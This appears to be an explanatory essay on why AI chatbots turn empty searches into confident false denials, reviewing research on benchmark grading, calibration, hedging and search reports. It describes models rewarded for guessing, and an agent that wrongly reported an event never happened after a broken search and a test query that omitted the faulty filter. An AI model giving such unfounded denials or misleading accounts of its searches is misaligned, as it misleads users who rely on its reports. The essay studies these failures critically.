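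Some people defend the phrase "no evidence." *Zvi's Law of No Evidence*, a post by another author, distinguishes explorers who looked for Bigfoot and failed to find him from a world where nobody looked. One commenter replied that people who say there is no evidence of Bigfoot mean that they have examined the reported sightings and found them worthless, and that he is too improbable to need further refutation. That is fair for Bigfoot, but not for an ordinary practice like resting land. Another commenter observed that people say "no evidence" only when somebody has offered some. The planner probably asked about a seventh year because he had heard something. If he had, what he heard is evidence, even if it is weak, and the chatbot's answer was false.

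*Heuristic*, a forum post, proposes saying "no reason to suggest" instead. For the hill farmers that would be an even stronger denial, since farmers in many places have good reasons to rest land. It is safer to state which case applies. The facts in these replacements are invented:

| What "no evidence" stands for | What to write instead |
|---|---|
| Nobody has studied it | "I found no survey of farming customs in this valley, so I can't tell whether the farmers rest their fields." |
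| Somebody looked and didn't find it | "A 2024 survey asked 60 randomly chosen households, and none of them rests its fields." |
| Something contradicts it | "Harvest records show a crop on every field in each of the last 14 years, so the farmers don't rest them every seventh year." |

A model that answers from memory is in a fourth position, because it hasn't searched. One of Mowshowitz's commenters compares this to being asked, before opening the fridge, whether there is any milk left. The honest answer is "I don't recall anything about this, but I haven't searched."

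### Why models give firm answers instead

The usual way of grading models discourages them from reporting that they found nothing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which appeared in 2025 and in *Nature* in 2026, Adam Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so any guess with some chance of being right is better than a blank. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit.

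This kind of grading can rank a worse model higher. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gets slightly more answers right than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and is wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

The errors start in pretraining. No pattern predicts a person's birthday, so a model can learn it only from text that states it. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a newly pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but a developer who wants high benchmark scores has a reason not to do this. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different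 wrong dates in three attempts.

Their remedy is to put a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question and to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. A model whose answer has probability c of being right then earns, on average,

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when c is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The 2025 version lists 2 points for 0.75, but the formula gives 3.)

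After an empty search with coverage of 0.03, the probability that the hill farmers have no seventh-year rest is 0.51. The table shows what a model would earn on average by answering "no":

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary grading) | 0 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.96 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.90 |

Under ordinary grading, the model should deny the custom every time. Denying it is still just worthwhile at a threshold of 0.5, because a coin flip gets half of all yes-or-no questions right. A benchmark about customs would need a threshold well above 0.5.

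Kalai and colleagues point out that web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since ordinary grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds no clear answer. They also accept that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories. For the planner, "I don't know" is better than a false denial, but it doesn't show whether the model looked or where. The 2025 version is an argument about incentives and includes no experiment that trains a model under the new scoring and measures how much its behaviour changes.

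### Scoring a stated probability

A grader can also ask for a probability and grade it with the Brier score, where lower is better. Suppose half of the customs that people ask about in places like the valley are real. A model that always gives a probability of 5% scores 0.95² on the real ones and 0.05² on the others, an average of 0.45. A model that always gives 49% averages 0.25. Ordinary grading would give both models the same score, because both rate "no" as more likely and would get the same half of the questions right.

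The score doesn't simply reward timidity. Suppose that in a well-documented district only one in twenty of the customs that a search fails to find is real:

| Stated probability that the custom exists | Half are real | One in twenty is real |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 49% | 0.25 | 0.24 |

A model does well in both columns only if it can tell the two places apart.

Grading also requires knowing which customs are real. If developers labelled every custom missing from the web as non-existent, the penalty per question would be 0.0025 for an answer of 5% and 0.24 for an answer of 49%, so the scoring would favour false denials.

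### Declining, hedging and being vague

Declining to answer is the simplest way for a model to handle uncertainty. It prevents false denials, but the model often also leaves questions about real things unanswered, as in HalluLens.

A model could instead answer and give its confidence as a percentage. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*, tested this on 685,000 answers that up to 20 open models gave to science and mathematics questions. The models mostly used the same few high percentages, and in ordinary chat models these had no meaningful relation to whether the answer was right. Some reasoning models, especially OpenAI's gpt-oss family, did better on hard questions. The most reliable measure was how often the same answer came up among ten generated for each question. Answers that came up more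 often were more likely to be correct.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers is less promising for claims of absence. A model with no information about the valley could answer "no" ten times out of ten, because it lacks the same information each time. Müller and colleagues used only English questions with known answers, so they couldn't have seen this problem.

Hedging words come more naturally than percentages, but their meaning shifts. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) studied 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They measured the level of confidence that each phrase stood for in a given model by checking how often the model's other answers to the same question contradicted the sentences where it used the phrase. This method doesn't assume that a model uses "perhaps" as people do.

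Within one set of questions, the confidence associated with each phrase was fairly stable. Confidence in new sentences differed from a phrase's usual level by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. Across different sets, the difference grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. The models seemed to rank their phrases consistently from weak to strong, but much of that order came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the agreement in ranking between sets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

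In all 13 models, a given hedging phrase, such as "probably", tended to stand for more confidence on question sets where the model was more accurate, with correlations from 0.07 to 0.70. A reader who has learned how far to trust a model's "probably" about medicine therefore can't assume that the word means the same about farming customs.

A model can also make its claim less specific until it is likely to be true. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, automated this in four steps:

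1. Generate 100 answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing.
2. Start from the most common answer and add similar ones, forming larger and larger sets.
3. Have a model write a vaguer claim that covers each set.
4. Use questions with known answers to find how large the set must be to reach a chosen accuracy.

On two collections of factual questions, accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer, and the results on new questions stayed within the method's guaranteed range. Just telling the model to be less specific worked worse, because it tended to use words like "someone". The marking accepted vaguer answers as correct, so the accuracy score doesn't reflect the lost detail. In one example, the trained system changed a man's exact date of birth to the year 1994, which is reasonable. At a higher confidence setting, it gave a useless answer, saying that he was born on "a day that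 is not a typical or common birthdate".

This approach suits the case of the hill farmers in principle. "The pages I found don't mention a seventh-year rest" is a weaker claim than "the farmers have no such custom", and it is true. But the method produces vaguer claims only when the model's answers differ from one another. If all 100 answers are "no", the method leaves the denial unchanged. The weaker claim has to come from a record of what the model searched.

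### Confidence in smaller languages

Most of this research uses English. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) studied African languages and measured the share of questions a model can answer in each without exceeding its English error rate. It also tested Platt scaling, a standard method that fits a curve to turn a model's raw confidence scores into better probabilities. Platt scaling improved calibration in the African languages but did not change the share of questions the model could answer within that error rate.

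Suppose a model gives one wrong answer with 90% confidence and one right answer with 80%. The curve might lower these to a more realistic 60% and 50%, but the wrong answer still ranks above the right one. A model that withholds its least confident answers will still withhold the right one first. To answer more questions safely, it would have to get better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

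The same paper cites earlier findings that a model's stated confidence in low-resource languages can be nearly the same number every time. It also cites earlier findings that instruction tuning can raise a model's confidence when it uses languages absent from the tuning data, with little or no gain in accuracy.

*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports that a single confidence threshold lets through different shares of inputs in different languages, and that translating the inputs narrows the gap. It also cites evidence that thresholds chosen without statistical safeguards exceeded their error limit in about half of the settings tested. Thresholds set by the procedure Jiang and colleagues use did so in 7.8%. More important here, the paper cites a finding that calibrating on a mixture of groups can distort the results for individual groups, so a guarantee that holds on average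 across many languages may fail for the smallest ones.

Both papers vary the language of the question, but the planner may well ask in fluent English about people who write very little in any language. A separate threshold for each language wouldn't help him.

### Reporting the search

In *"Not found" is not "does not exist"*, published in August 2026, the technologist Rajiv Pant described an AI agent that someone had asked to check whether an event took place. The agent searched a chat workspace, got no results and wrongly told the person that the event never happened.

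The agent had entered a display name in a field that expected an ID, and the software returned an empty list instead of an error. Another search produced so much output that the software saved it to a file, which the agent never opened. The agent had run a test query to confirm that the search tool worked, but the query left out the faulty filter, so the test passed.

Pant recommends that an agent name the source, search terms and restrictions behind every empty result, open any output that the software cut short, and compare the search with and without its filters. He also recommends a *positive control*, a search for an item known to exist that uses the same restrictions as the real search. In his demonstration with four short messages, a search for "alpha" in one channel on 3 January finds nothing, while a search for "beta" with the same channel and date finds the expected message. This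 shows that the filters work, and because the four messages are the whole collection, the agent can state outright that none of them matches.

Web search is never that complete, but a known item is still useful. A model could look for a page on the valley's bean planting that it has reason to believe is online. If the search misses that page, it could just as easily have missed one on the resting year. The known page should be about as obscure as the missing one, because almost any search will find a national festival. Several known pages give a rough number. If a search finds two out of ten, the chance of finding a page that is online is somewhere around 0.2, and coverage can't be higher than that. (Ten pages give only a loose estimate.)

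A report on the seventh-year question could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Do farmers in the valley rest their fields every seventh year? |
| Source | One web index, searched on 4 December 2026 |
| Languages | English (3 queries), national language (4), farmers' language (2 spellings) |
| Pages read | 11 of 40 results |
| Known items | Found the harvest festival; missed the school's page on bean planting |
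| Not searched | Books, recordings, the district land survey |
| Result | No page mentions a resting year, and none claims to list the valley's farming customs in full |

The program that runs the searches should fill in the queries, dates and page counts from its own log. A model that writes them from memory could list a search it never made, which would make a guess look like research. Most users won't want the whole table, so a chatbot could show one sentence and link to the rest.

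### When silence counts as "insufficient"

An easier safeguard is to instruct a fact-checking model how to label claims that the evidence doesn't mention. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. They then had another model check claims from samples of these articles against Wikipedia or selected websites and label them "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient". If the evidence didn't mention the matter, the checker had to choose "insufficient" rather than "refuted". A program enforced this rule by searching the checker's explanations for phrases such as "does not mention", and it overturned 2.3% of the refutations.

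The rule makes a large difference for obscure subjects. GPT-5-mini's articles started from the American engineer Vannevar Bush and spread outwards link by link. The table covers subjects with a Wikipedia article:

| Distance from the first article | Supported | Insufficient | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 link | 94% | 4% | 2% |
| 3 links | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 6 links | 56% | 43% | 1% |

If silence had counted as refutation, the error rate six links out would have been 44% instead of 1%.

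Neither figure measures the real error rate. Saeed and Razniewski's data don't establish their conclusion that the model isn't asserting more falsehoods about obscure subjects and that the evidence just doesn't cover what it knows. An article too thin to confirm 43% of the claims is also too thin to contradict invented ones. If a model invented a harvest goddess for the hill farmers, this checker would label the claim "insufficient" too. The true share of correct claims could therefore be anywhere from 56% to 99%.

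The rule is too strict when a source is complete. Suppose a survey lists every crop rotation in use in the valley, and a seventh-year rest is not on the list. A checker that answered "refuted" and explained that the full list does not mention such a rest would be right, but the program would overrule it. This rarely matters for LLMpedia, whose evidence is one encyclopedia article or a few web pages. A chatbot that also consults registers and surveys needs an exception. It could allow "refuted" when the source is complete for everything the question asks about and the checker gives evidence that it is complete. The chatbot should also split "insufficient", which currently covers both a custom with a probability of 0.49 and one with a probability of 0.05.

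### Three answers about the resting year

With a prior of 0.5, the chatbot's original sentence could become any of these, depending on what it had searched:

| Coverage | Probability after the search | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.49 | "I can't tell whether these farmers rest their fields every seventh year. I searched in three languages and found nothing on crop rotation in this valley, where people put little in writing. Ask a farmer or the district office before you budget for seven harvests." |
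| 0.5 | 0.33 | "Perhaps not, but check. Two detailed studies of farming in the valley don't mention a seventh-year rest. Studies like these miss about half of local customs." |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | "Very probably not. In 2024 a survey asked nearly every household what it had planted over the past ten years, and none reported a seventh-year rest." |

The first answer has no percentage because 0.49 comes almost entirely from the prior, and including it would suggest that the search had measured something. The second answer, "perhaps not, but check", would still be good advice if the estimate of coverage were fairly inaccurate. The probability would be 0.41 if the studies covered 30% of customs and 0.23 if they covered 70%. The third answer is a denial that states its basis. It needs no caveat about the limits of written sources, because the farmers were surveyed directly.

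### What careful answers cost

If a chatbot adds the same warning to every answer, the warning carries no information. In Liu and Cohan's results, models handle the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences best, and a model loses that contrast if it hedges even about well-known facts, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower.

Some denials are also too important to weaken. When a parent asks whether the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, the answer is no. Researchers have searched extensively for a link, and a 2019 Danish study of more than 650,000 children found no increased risk. A model trained to treat every missing record as inconclusive could needlessly leave that parent in doubt.

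Caution about missing records can also make slander seem plausible. If a user asks whether the hill farmers poison their neighbours' wells, "I can't tell, because few of their customs are written down" would be a dreadful answer. People have made such accusations against their neighbours for centuries, almost always falsely, so the prior is very low, and finding no evidence doesn't raise it. Here "no reason to suggest" is the right phrase. But a model learns what is far-fetched from the same lopsided text as its other priors, so it could also dismiss a real but unfamiliar custom.

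Readers may also ignore the caveat. The evidence on this is mixed but fairly encouraging. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but" had weaker, statistically insignificant effects. "I can't tell" may therefore work better than "the evidence is unclear".

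Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that people trusted a model's answers more when the explanations were longer, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. A long, careful search report could therefore make an empty result seem like stronger evidence than it is, which is another reason to keep the table behind a link.

Both experiments used questions with known answers, and readers may respond differently to a report that a search found nothing. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving the original sentence to 100 people and the first rewritten answer to another 100, then asking everyone how many harvests to budget for over seven years and whether they would call the farmers first.
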